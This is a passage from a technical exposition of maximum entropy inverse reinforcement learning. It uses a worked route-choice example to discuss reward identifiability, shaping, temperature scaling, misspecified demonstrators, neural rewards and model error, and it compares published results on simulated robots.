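ψ_t(s) − Σ P(s′|s, a) ψ_{t+1}(s′) + Σ P(s′|s, a) ψ_{t+1}(s′) = ψ_t(s).

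Q rises by ψ_t(s) for every action in the state, so V, the log-sum-exp of Q over actions, rises by the same amount. This completes the induction and leaves the action probabilities exp(Q − V) unchanged.

The converse also holds. Suppose that adding h to the reward leaves every action probability unchanged. Then Q − V is unchanged, so every Q_t(s, a) changes by the same amount as V_t(s). Call this change ψ_t(s). By the recursion, the change in Q_t(s, a) is also h_t(s, a) plus the expected value of ψ_{t+1}, so h has the form of u.

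Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards that lead to a given policy under entropy regularisation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the finite-state results to continuous states and actions. They also show that the flat directions, which make up the kernel of the Hessian, are the same at every θ. The shaping formula depends on the transitions but not the weights, and all soft-optimal policies reach the same states, so a change that has no effect at one θ has no effect at any other. An analyst can therefore look for flat directions at θ = 0, before collecting any demonstrations, and more data from the same environment will not remove them.

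With motorway stretches as the only feature, the commute has no flat direction and the fitted weight is unique, but only because a single weight on stretches cannot express a deposit. If every state and action can have its own reward, each step has |S||A| unknown rewards and only |S|(|A| − 1) free action probabilities to determine them, which leaves one number per state, its potential, undetermined.

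### Preferences measured against noise

At temperature β, the soft-optimal policy picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), and the soft value is β log Σ exp(Q/β). Dividing the recursion by β gives the recursion for temperature 1 with reward r/β, so only θ/β affects behaviour. A weight of 8.34 at temperature 10 fits the ten drivers exactly as well as a weight of 0.834 at temperature 1.

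The fitted weight therefore measures a preference relative to the noise in the choices. In the economists' version of the model, drivers have private reasons for each choice, and the value of these reasons has a standard deviation of 1.28 at a temperature of 1. A motorway stretch is then worth about 0.65 standard deviations. If a second group of drivers has a fitted weight of 0.417, they may care half as much about motorways as the first group, or care equally but choose with twice as much noise.

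Ratios of weights avoid this problem because the temperature cancels. If the model also had a weight of −0.4 per euro of toll, a stretch would be worth about 2.1 euros at any temperature.

Gleave and Toyer list scale, along with shaping, as a difference between rewards that never changes the optimal policy, which is true for an agent that maximises reward alone. But a soft-optimal agent with a fixed temperature changes its policy when the reward is rescaled. For example, doubling the weight from 0.834 raises the share of route C from 62% to 82%.

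### The same fit, different predictions

We can ignore flat directions if we only want to reproduce behaviour in the original environment. They matter when the transitions change, because a shaping term defined by the original transitions can alter behaviour under new ones.

Suppose that roadworks appear on the approach road to the motorway. On half of all mornings, drivers who take that road are diverted straight to the office before they reach the second junction, with no reward and no further choice. A driver who paid a deposit of k then gets it back only half the time. The soft value of the junction without a deposit is 2.03, so the approach road is now worth

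−k + 0.5 × (2.03 + k) = 1.01 − k/2.

Before the roadworks it was worth 2.03 for every k. The table compares three deposits with the reward log π(a|s), the logarithm of each observed action probability:

| Reward | Route A | Approach road | B at junction | C at junction | Take approach road, before | Take approach road, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 88% | 73% |
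| k = 4 | 0 | −4 | 4.83 | 5.67 | 88% | 27% |
| k = −4 | 0 | 4 | −3.17 | −2.33 | 88% | 95% |
| log π | −2.15 | −0.12 | −1.19 | −0.36 | 88% | 88% |

All four rewards give the original choices the same likelihood. Since k can be any number, the original data are compatible with any prediction strictly between 0% and 100%. Removing the entropy doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because an agent that only maximises reward takes the approach road at k = 0 and route A at k = 4.

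Rawat and Rust use the log-probability reward to show that a perfect fit can reveal little about the expert's reward. Its soft values are zero under any transitions, so an agent with this reward keeps the same choice probabilities however the roads change.

Some predictions are safe even when the reward isn't identified. Suppose that, in the commute with accidents, B's reward doesn't depend on whether C is open. Everyone on the approach road still reaches the junction and gets the deposit back, so every k predicts that 86% of drivers take that road. A prediction is safe if every shaping of the old environment is still a shaping of the new one. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) for results on which predictions are still safe under partial identification.

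### Fixing one reward in each state

Economists often identify the reward by assuming they know its value for one action in every state, called an anchor action. This assumption supplies the one missing number per state.

For example, suppose we know that B is worth 0.83 at the junction and A is worth 0 at home. Drivers at the junction take B with probability 0.303. Since log π = Q − V, the soft value there is 0.83 − log 0.303 = 2.03, and C must be worth 2.03 + log 0.697 = 1.67. At home, drivers take A with probability 0.116, so the soft value is 2.15. They take the approach road with probability 0.884, so its total value is 2.15 + log 0.884 = 2.03. This equals the soft value at the junction, so the road itself has a reward of zero.

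Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If we had wrongly set B's reward to 0, the fit to the original data would still be perfect, so we could not detect the mistake from those data. But both C and the approach road would get a reward of 0.83, and we would predict that 81% of drivers take the approach road after the roadworks begin, instead of 73%.

An anchor is more credible when an action actually ends the process. In Lee and colleagues' (2026) study of serial fiction, which Rawat and Rust describe, readers can stop at any episode. Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping, and all later rewards, to zero.

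Assuming that the reward is linear in a few known features also restricts it, and this restriction is often enough to identify the reward. The choice of features then serves the same purpose as an anchor and needs the same kind of justification.

### Observing the same reward in two environments

Demonstrations under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can replace the anchor. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward stays the same, the two sets of demonstrations together determine it up to a constant.

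The idea is to solve for the soft values. In an environment with transitions P₁ and discount factor γ₁, the formula for the policy gives

r(s, a) = log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s, a) V₁(s′).

The second environment gives the same equation with its own policy and soft values. Equating the two expressions for r leaves |S||A| linear equations in the 2|S| unknown soft values.

These equations can still have several solutions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward. An added constant can never be identified, because adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(1 − γ₁) in one environment and c/(1 − γ₂) in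 the other.

In the commute, we could determine the size of the deposit by observing drivers during the roadworks. If 73% take the approach road, k is 0, and if 27% do, k is 4. Observing them on mornings with accidents would not help, however many mornings we recorded, because drivers get the deposit back in both environments.

Different discount factors work because a delayed refund is worth less than the original charge. At γ = 0.9, drivers lose 0.4 on a deposit of 4, so 81% take the approach road instead of 86%. This difference is much smaller than the one during the roadworks, so detecting it would take roughly 200 drivers instead of a handful. We would also have to know the discount factors and be sure that patient and impatient drivers have the same reward. Rawat and Rust mention a result by Yao and colleagues (2024) that experts with different planning horizons can reveal both the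 reward and the discount factors.

Two environments can satisfy the condition, and so identify the reward, but still leave large errors in the estimate. Suppose we observe a thousand drivers before the roadworks and a thousand during them. If the roadworks divert drivers on half of all mornings, the standard error of k is about 0.17. If they divert drivers on one morning in a hundred, the standard error is about 14, and the data are nearly useless for estimating k.

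If we only need to predict behaviour in new environments, a weaker condition may be enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two experts who share a reward but have different transitions and discount factors. According to Rawat and Rust, it proves that linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even when the reward is not fully identified. Sampling error raises further difficulties. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their 2024 paper on transferring rewards needed the demonstrations to cover all states to recover the weights, and that their 2026 theorem drops this assumption.

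One environment is sometimes enough if the task has a finite horizon and we know that the reward is the same at every step. Shaping at the last step adds only ψ(s), which doesn't depend on the action. Any undetected change in the reward must therefore depend only on the state, and the agent must be unable to influence how much of it to expect later. In most environments, only a constant meets this condition. One exception is a knight on a chessboard, which alternates between black and white squares whatever it does, so its moves can't show whether white squares are rewarded. Rawat and Rust cite a theorem by Kim and colleagues (2021) that rules out such periodic environments, and Cao and colleagues generalise it to necessary and sufficient conditions.

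Another option is to ask people which of two outcomes they prefer. Gleave and Toyer point out that such questions can resolve the ambiguity but require more mental effort from the person.

### When the demonstrator is not soft-optimal

So far the demonstrator has chosen by softmax for some reward in the model. To see what happens otherwise, let E be any demonstrator's policy and let φ̃ be its true feature expectation. The identity for sequential decisions then gives

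g(θ) = H(E) + KL(E‖π_θ),

where the last term is the accumulated divergence of the demonstrator from the model. H(E) doesn't depend on θ, so minimising the dual finds the soft-optimal policy closest to the demonstrator in KL divergence. This can still be far away.

Suppose five drivers take A and five take C. The mean is 1, so the fitted weight is 0, and the model puts a third of the drivers on B, which nobody uses. The features match, but the divergence is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41 nats per driver. The log-likelihood of the ten choices is −10.99 under the model and −6.93 under the observed frequencies. A positive weight would improve the fit for the drivers on C, but it would worsen the fit for those on A by more.

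This is the global optimum, so a better search can't improve it. A larger sample with the same proportions gives the same weight.

Such data could come from two groups of drivers, one that seeks motorways and one that avoids them. The estimate of 0 describes an indifferent driver, but neither group contains one. Fitting the groups separately, with a squared penalty of λ = 0.1, gives weights of 1.82 and −1.82.

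The poor fit is easy to notice here, because if the three routes were equally likely, the chance that all ten drivers would avoid B is less than 2%. This kind of check is impossible with a more flexible reward that gives every state and action its own value, because the log-probability reward then fits any demonstrator who uses every action, whether or not they choose by softmax. Observing the demonstrator in two environments makes the check possible again, because there are usually more equations than unknown soft values.

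False beliefs can also bias the weight while barely affecting the fit. Suppose drivers with a true weight of 0.834 don't know about the accidents on C and plan as if it were always open. They average 1.377 stretches. Fitting a model in which they know the true closure rate gives a weight of about 0.93, because their misplaced optimism looks like a stronger liking for motorways. The model's action probabilities are within about two percentage points of the drivers' own, so only a large sample would reveal the problem.

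Economists use the term "rational expectations" for the assumption that people know the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that infers beliefs instead of rewards. In it, Anderson and colleagues (2025) assume that a server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, and use the choice of serves to infer what the players believe about their chances.

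### What a poor fit still guarantees

Matched features still guarantee equal expected reward under any reward linear in those features, because that argument doesn't require the demonstrator to be soft-optimal. But the guarantee applies only to the group as a whole. If the five drivers on C value each stretch at 1, they earn 2 each, while the fitted policy would earn them only 1.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the guarantee to estimated features and weights of limited size. If the true reward lies in the class that the learner searches, the learner's shortfall is at most

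β × (range of the causal entropy) + 2 × (largest error in estimating any reward in the class).

The entropy term appears because a limit on the weights can leave the features mismatched. Suppose all drivers take C, each stretch is worth 1, and the weight can't exceed 1. At a temperature of 1, the fitted policy averages 1.58 stretches instead of 2, so the shortfall is 0.42 and the bound is 1.10. At a temperature of 0.1, the shortfall almost disappears and the bound falls to 0.11. When the weights are limited, a lower temperature therefore reduces how far the fitted policy can fall short of the expert.

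Neither term depends on how closely the model reproduces the demonstrator's choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour contrast this with behavioural cloning. They cite a result by Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) that the errors of methods which ignore the environment's dynamics can grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. Cloning has the advantage when the demonstrator's policy is simple but no reward in the class produces it. Cloning would reproduce the even split between A and C exactly.

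The forecasting argument that maximum entropy minimises the worst-case loss doesn't assume softmax choice either. If a forecaster knows only that drivers average one stretch, assigning probability 1/3 to each route gives a log loss of log 3, or about 1.10, per driver, however they reach that average. More generally, when transitions are deterministic, the fitted log-probabilities are linear in the features plus a constant, so every demonstrator with the same average features gives the same expected loss.

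Without the softmax assumption, though, θ is only the multiplier on the matching constraint, which is the rate at which the highest possible entropy falls as the required mean rises. For the original ten drivers, raising that mean from 1.50 to 1.51 would lower the highest possible entropy by about 0.008, regardless of how much the drivers value motorways.

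## What survives when the reward is non-linear or the dynamics are unknown?

A linear reward makes the dual objective convex in the weights and gives a fixed list of feature averages to match. A non-linear reward can lose both. The convexity itself doesn't come from the features, though. For any reward function r, let J*(r) be the highest expected reward plus causal entropy that a policy can reach, and let

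g(r) = J*(r) − the average total reward of the demonstrations under r.

J* is again a maximum of affine functions, this time of r, so g is convex in r. If a neural network computes r, g is still convex in the network's output but may not be convex in the network's weights.

g is guaranteed to be convex only if the reward is linear in its parameters, apart from a constant. A reward that is convex in its parameters isn't enough, because g subtracts the average recorded reward, which adds a concave term.

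A reward can be linear in its parameters and still depend on the situation in complicated ways. One example is a kernel expansion, r(z) = Σ cᵢ k(z, zᵢ), where the kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two situations z and z′ are, and the zᵢ are chosen anchor points. This reward is linear in the coefficients cᵢ, and its features are the similarities to each anchor. Alkır and colleagues allow every reward in the function space that a kernel generates, and this space may have infinitely many dimensions. They prove that any parameters at which the gradient of the expected log-likelihood is zero also minimise the dual, and that the resulting policy solves the maximum entropy problem.

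### One weight written as two

To see what can go wrong, write the drivers' weight on a motorway stretch as a product, θ = w₁w₂. The product can take any value, so the best fit is still θ = 0.834. But the gradient now has the components

w₂(μ − 1.5) and w₁(μ − 1.5),

where μ is the model's mean number of stretches. Both are zero at (0, 0), although the model averages one stretch there and the drivers average 1.5.

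| (w₁, w₂) | θ | Model's mean stretches | Dual objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.099 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.994 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | −0.25 | 0.84 | 1.244 |
| (0.913, 0.913) | 0.834 | 1.50 | 0.901 |
| (−0.913, −0.913) | 0.834 | 1.50 | 0.901 |

The objective falls from (0, 0) if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions, so this point is a saddle. It also lies halfway between two global minima and has a higher value than either, so the objective is not even quasiconvex.

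This saddle is fairly harmless. Every other point with zero gradient has μ = 1.5 and is a global minimum, so a search from a random start will almost always reach one, though it may take longer than gradient descent on θ. From w₁ = w₂ = 0.01 with a step size of 1, the product is still below 0.07 after eight updates and comes within 0.04 of the solution after 14. Gradient descent on θ, starting from zero, gets that close in four.

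Other parametrisations can create local minima that trap gradient descent. For example, θ = (w³ − 3w)/4 can also take any value, but it has a local maximum of 0.5 at w = −1, below the required 0.834. The dual objective therefore has a local minimum there, with a value of 0.930 and a mean of 1.32 stretches. Gradient descent from w = 0 with a step size of 1 ends at this point, although w = 2.14 would fit perfectly.

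### Matching features that depend on the weights

The envelope theorem still applies, so the gradient of the dual is

E[Σ ∇r(s_t, a_t; w)] − the average of Σ ∇r(s_t, a_t; w) over the demonstrations,

where the expectation is under the soft-optimal policy for the current reward and ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to its parameters. For a linear reward, ∇r is just φ. For a neural network, backpropagation computes it. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* derives the same difference, with the opposite sign, for the expected discounted log-likelihood.

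Where the likelihood's gradient is zero, the model's average of ∇r therefore equals the demonstrations' average. The components of ∇r act as features here, but they change with w. In the product example, they are the number of stretches multiplied by w₂ and by w₁. Both are zero at the saddle, so every policy matches the demonstrations' averages there.

Part of the maximum entropy interpretation survives if the last layer of the network is linear. The reward is then v·f(s, a), where the earlier layers compute f and v holds the last layer's weights. If the gradient with respect to v is zero, the model matches the averages of f, and its policy is soft-optimal for a linear reward in f. By the duality for linear rewards, that policy has the highest causal entropy among policies that match those averages. But f is learned in the fit, so a search from another starting point can end with different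 features. At the saddle, f is zero everywhere, so matching it imposes no constraint, and the policy with the highest entropy is the equal three-way split.

Without a linear last layer, the fitted policy may not have the highest entropy among the policies that match the expected gradient of the reward. At the local minimum at w = −1, ∇r is zero for every route, so every policy matches. The equal split has the highest entropy of these, but the fitted policy, with θ = 0.5, is not the equal split.

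### Planning and learning in a single loop

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) replaces the linear reward with a neural network. Its method, like the linear ones, solves the whole planning problem before each update of the reward. This takes a lot of computation when the state is, for example, the position and speed of every joint of a robot.

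*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* replaces the full solution with a single improvement of the policy. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the soft value of each action under the current reward, assuming that the agent follows the current policy afterwards.
2. Form a new policy that picks actions with probability proportional to the exponentials of these values.
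3. Sample one trajectory from the demonstrations and one from the new policy.
4. Add up ∇r along each trajectory, and move the parameters by a step size times the recorded sum minus the sampled one.

The policy is never quite optimal for the current reward, so the gradient estimate is biased. The proof shows that the bias stays small if the reward changes slowly. Each policy improvement multiplies the error in the soft values by at most the discount factor γ, and each reward update adds an error proportional to the change in the parameters. With a step size proportional to 1/√K for a run of K iterations, the squared gradient, averaged over the run, is of order 1/√K. Halving the typical size of the gradient can therefore take 16 times as many iterations.

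This guarantees a point where the gradient is nearly zero. With a linear reward, the likelihood at such a point is close to its maximum, but with a non-linear reward the point may be the saddle at (0, 0) or the trap at w = −1. The theorem also assumes that ∇r is bounded and changes smoothly with the parameters. Networks with the common ReLU activation violate the smoothness condition because ReLU has a kink at zero. In the journal version, Zeng and colleagues add that their constants grow with the number of states and actions, and they leave neural-network policies to future work.

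### Results on simulated robots

The experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and a single expert trajectory for each robot. One version of the method learned a reward that depends only on the state, and the other a reward that depends on the state and action. The strongest competitor was f-IRL, which learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. These are the average total rewards over six random seeds:

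| Robot | Behavioural cloning | f-IRL | Likelihood, state only | Likelihood, state and action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The better of the two versions beats f-IRL on every robot, by 1% to 9%, but neither version beats it on all of them. With five expert trajectories, Zeng and colleagues report that the state-and-action version beats f-IRL on four of the five robots and the state-only version on one. The advantage over behavioural cloning is much larger and more convincing. A single trajectory covers few states, and cloning doesn't teach the policy what to do once it drifts away from them, whereas the other methods can train in the simulator.

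A harder test is whether the learned reward is useful in a different environment. A disabled version of an ant-shaped robot scored 188 when trained on a state-only reward learned from the original robot, compared with 156 for f-IRL and 320 for the true reward. The learned reward therefore transfers only partly. Restricting the reward to states probably helps, because it excludes many of the shaping terms that depend on the original transitions.

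### When can a neural reward reach the global optimum?

Zeng and colleagues expect their global guarantee for linear rewards to extend to some very wide neural networks, but they don't prove it. They expect this because a wide network can change its output a lot while each weight barely moves. Its gradient ∇r then stays almost constant during training, so the reward is nearly linear in the change in the weights.

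In the product example, let θ be the sum of 10,000 products aᵢbᵢ, divided by 100, and start every aᵢ and bᵢ at 1 or −1 at random. Gradient descent can then raise θ by 0.834 while moving each factor by only about 0.004. The gradient is still zero at the point where all the factors are zero, but gradient descent never goes near it. In this regime, the network is close to a kernel method with fixed features, so it has a global guarantee but loses most of its ability to learn new features.

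Reaching the global optimum on the data doesn't guarantee good predictions. The dual computed from the demonstrations differs from its expected value by the gap between the recorded and expected reward. For rewards between 0 and C and a reward function fixed in advance, Zeng and colleagues show that this gap is at most

C/(1 − γ) × √(log(2/δ)/(2N))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of demonstrations. For C = 1, γ = 0.9 and a thousand demonstrations, this is 0.43 at 95% confidence.

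They then apply the bound to the fitted reward, which depends on the same data and so isn't fixed in advance. For linear rewards, bounding the error in the recorded features solves this problem, as it did for the choice of tolerance. A neural network has no fixed list of features, so a similar solution requires a limit on the variety of rewards the network can express.

### A reward that can be anything

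An unrestricted reward can include the logarithm of any policy's action probabilities. Minimising the dual over such rewards is behavioural cloning, by the equivalence Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved.

For the ten drivers, the best such reward gives −2.30 to route A, −1.20 to B and −0.51 to C. These are the logarithms of the drivers' route frequencies, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The soft value at home is therefore zero, and the dual objective is 0.898, the entropy of those frequencies. The reward fits the data perfectly but contains no information beyond the frequencies.

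Rearranging the formula for the soft-optimal policy shows that any reward is the log-probability of its own soft-optimal policy plus a shaping term. With deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, the shaping term doesn't change the dual, so minimising the dual over an unrestricted reward just copies the observed action frequencies in every visited state. The dual doesn't depend on behaviour in states that no demonstration visits.

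With random transitions, allowing every reward is worse than plain policy fitting, because the dual usually has no minimum. Suppose C is closed on one morning in five, and two of the nine drivers who reach the second junction find C closed. If we add 4M to the reward at the junction when C is closed and subtract M when it is open, the expected addition is 0.2 × 4M − 0.8 × M = 0, so J* and the policy don't change. But the average recorded reward rises by (2 × 4M − 7 × M)/10 = 0.1M, so the dual falls without limit as M grows. Either using only log-probability rewards or adding a squared penalty on the reward avoids this.

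A kernel can also leave the reward unrestricted. Alkır and colleagues tested a model of consumers choosing between two service providers, with four states and two actions. Their kernel has an anchor at each of the eight state-action pairs, so each pair can have any reward. The true reward is non-linear in the providers' market shares, but the method fixes those shares at the expert's values, which reduces the reward to eight numbers. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a kernel can learn how the reward depends on market shares.

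The expert in this experiment also always takes the same action in each state, so no finite parameters fit its behavior exactly. After 80,000 iterations, the largest error in an action probability was 0.065. The size of the gradient was 0.016, well below the upper bound of 0.14 that the paper's convergence theorem guarantees for a run of that length.

The restriction on the reward therefore distinguishes inverse reinforcement learning from cloning. When the demonstrator fits the model and transitions are deterministic, both methods have errors of order d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and d is the number of reward weights for inverse reinforcement learning or policy weights for cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, computation aside, learning a reward is preferable when a few reward weights explain behaviour that would be hard to describe directly as a policy.

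### Approximate planning

The proof of the duality uses the exact maximum J*(θ). An approximate planner returns a policy π whose expected reward plus entropy falls short of J*(θ) by ε. A dual value computed from π is too low by ε, so it may no longer be an upper bound on the entropy of matching policies.

For linear rewards, the damage to the objective is limited. Suppose that the search stops at θ because the planner's policy π matches the features. For any other weights θ′, J*(θ′) is at least H(π) + θ′·μ(π), so

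g(θ′) ≥ H(π) + θ′·(μ(π) − φ̃) = H(π) = g(θ) − ε.

The dual objective at θ is therefore within ε of its minimum. The argument uses only the planner's shortfall, whatever caused it. It doesn't work for non-linear rewards, because matching the averages of ∇r at one set of parameters does little to constrain the expected reward at another.

A small ε can still leave a large error in the weights. Suppose the planner for the three routes always returns the policy for a weight 0.2 lower than the one it received. The search then stops at θ = 1.034, where the planner's policy averages 1.5 stretches. The shortfall is only 0.009, but the estimate is 24% too high.

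Zeng and colleagues analyse planning error in their single-loop algorithm. If the estimated soft values of actions are always within ε of the true ones for the current policy, then the average squared gradient and the average error in the policy's log-probabilities both gain a term of order ε that more iterations don't remove. The constants can be large. Once the reward has almost stopped changing, the inequalities in their proof limit the error in the log-probabilities to 2ε + 4γε/(1 − γ)², which is 362ε at γ = 0.9. This is a worst case, and the robot results suggest typical errors are much smaller.

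### Estimated dynamics

Replacing the true transitions P with an estimate P̂ leaves the duality intact inside the estimated environment. The break comes in the step that links the dual to the demonstrator's likelihood. That step needs the soft value of the next state to equal its expectation on average, but the demonstrator's next states come from P and the computed expectation from P̂. If ĝ and V̂ are the dual objective and soft values in the estimated environment, then

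expected negative log-likelihood = ĝ(θ) + Σ E[E_P V̂(s_{t+1}) − E_P̂ V̂(s_{t+1})],

where the sum runs over transitions and the outer expectation is over the demonstrator's states and actions. Unlike transition noise, the extra term does not average out as the number of demonstrations grows.

Suppose that drivers follow the soft-optimal policy for θ = 1.272 and that C is closed on 20% of mornings, but the analyst has a different estimate of the closure rate. With a very large number of drivers, the two methods give:

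| Estimated closure rate | θ from the dual | θ from the action likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| 20% (correct) | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 30% | 1.62 | 1.33 |
| 50% | infinite | 1.45 |

The dual is convex, but it is much more sensitive to errors in the closure rate because θ must reproduce the recorded average of 1.5 stretches within the estimated environment. If the analyst underestimates closures, a weaker preference for the motorway is enough to produce that average. At an estimated closure rate of 50%, the average can reach 1.5 only if the driver heads for the motorway every day and always takes C when it is open, so θ is infinite. The action likelihood uses the closure rate only to value the approach road. The choices at the junction depend only on the driver's preference, and they keep the estimate near the true value.

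A simple bound on the extra term shows how model error builds up over a long trajectory. If P̂ misplaces at most a fraction η of the probability at each transition, the error at that transition is at most η times the range of the next soft values. With T steps, n actions and rewards that vary by at most R, the total is at most

η(R + log n) × T(T − 1)/2.

The bound on the error in the objective grows with the square of the horizon, because a mistake about the next state can affect all the reward that follows. The resulting error in the weights also depends on the objective's curvature.

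In the offline setting, the analyst has only a fixed dataset and can't sample new transitions to correct the model. Zeng and colleagues outline a method that first estimates the transitions by maximum likelihood, then fits the reward by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated actions. In the second step, it subtracts a penalty U(s, a) from the reward wherever the estimated transitions are uncertain, so that the fitted policy avoids those states and actions. They say it is unresolved how errors in the estimated transitions carry over to the reward estimate, and refer to a follow-up paper for details.

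With a linear reward, the corresponding dual remains convex after subtracting a known penalty U, because θ·φ − U is still affine in θ. But the offline method maximises the action likelihood, which can be non-convex when transitions are random. The penalty also affects the estimated reward. If the demonstrator often goes where the model is uncertain, the fit has to raise the reward there to offset U, and the analyst may mistake the increase for the demonstrator's preference.
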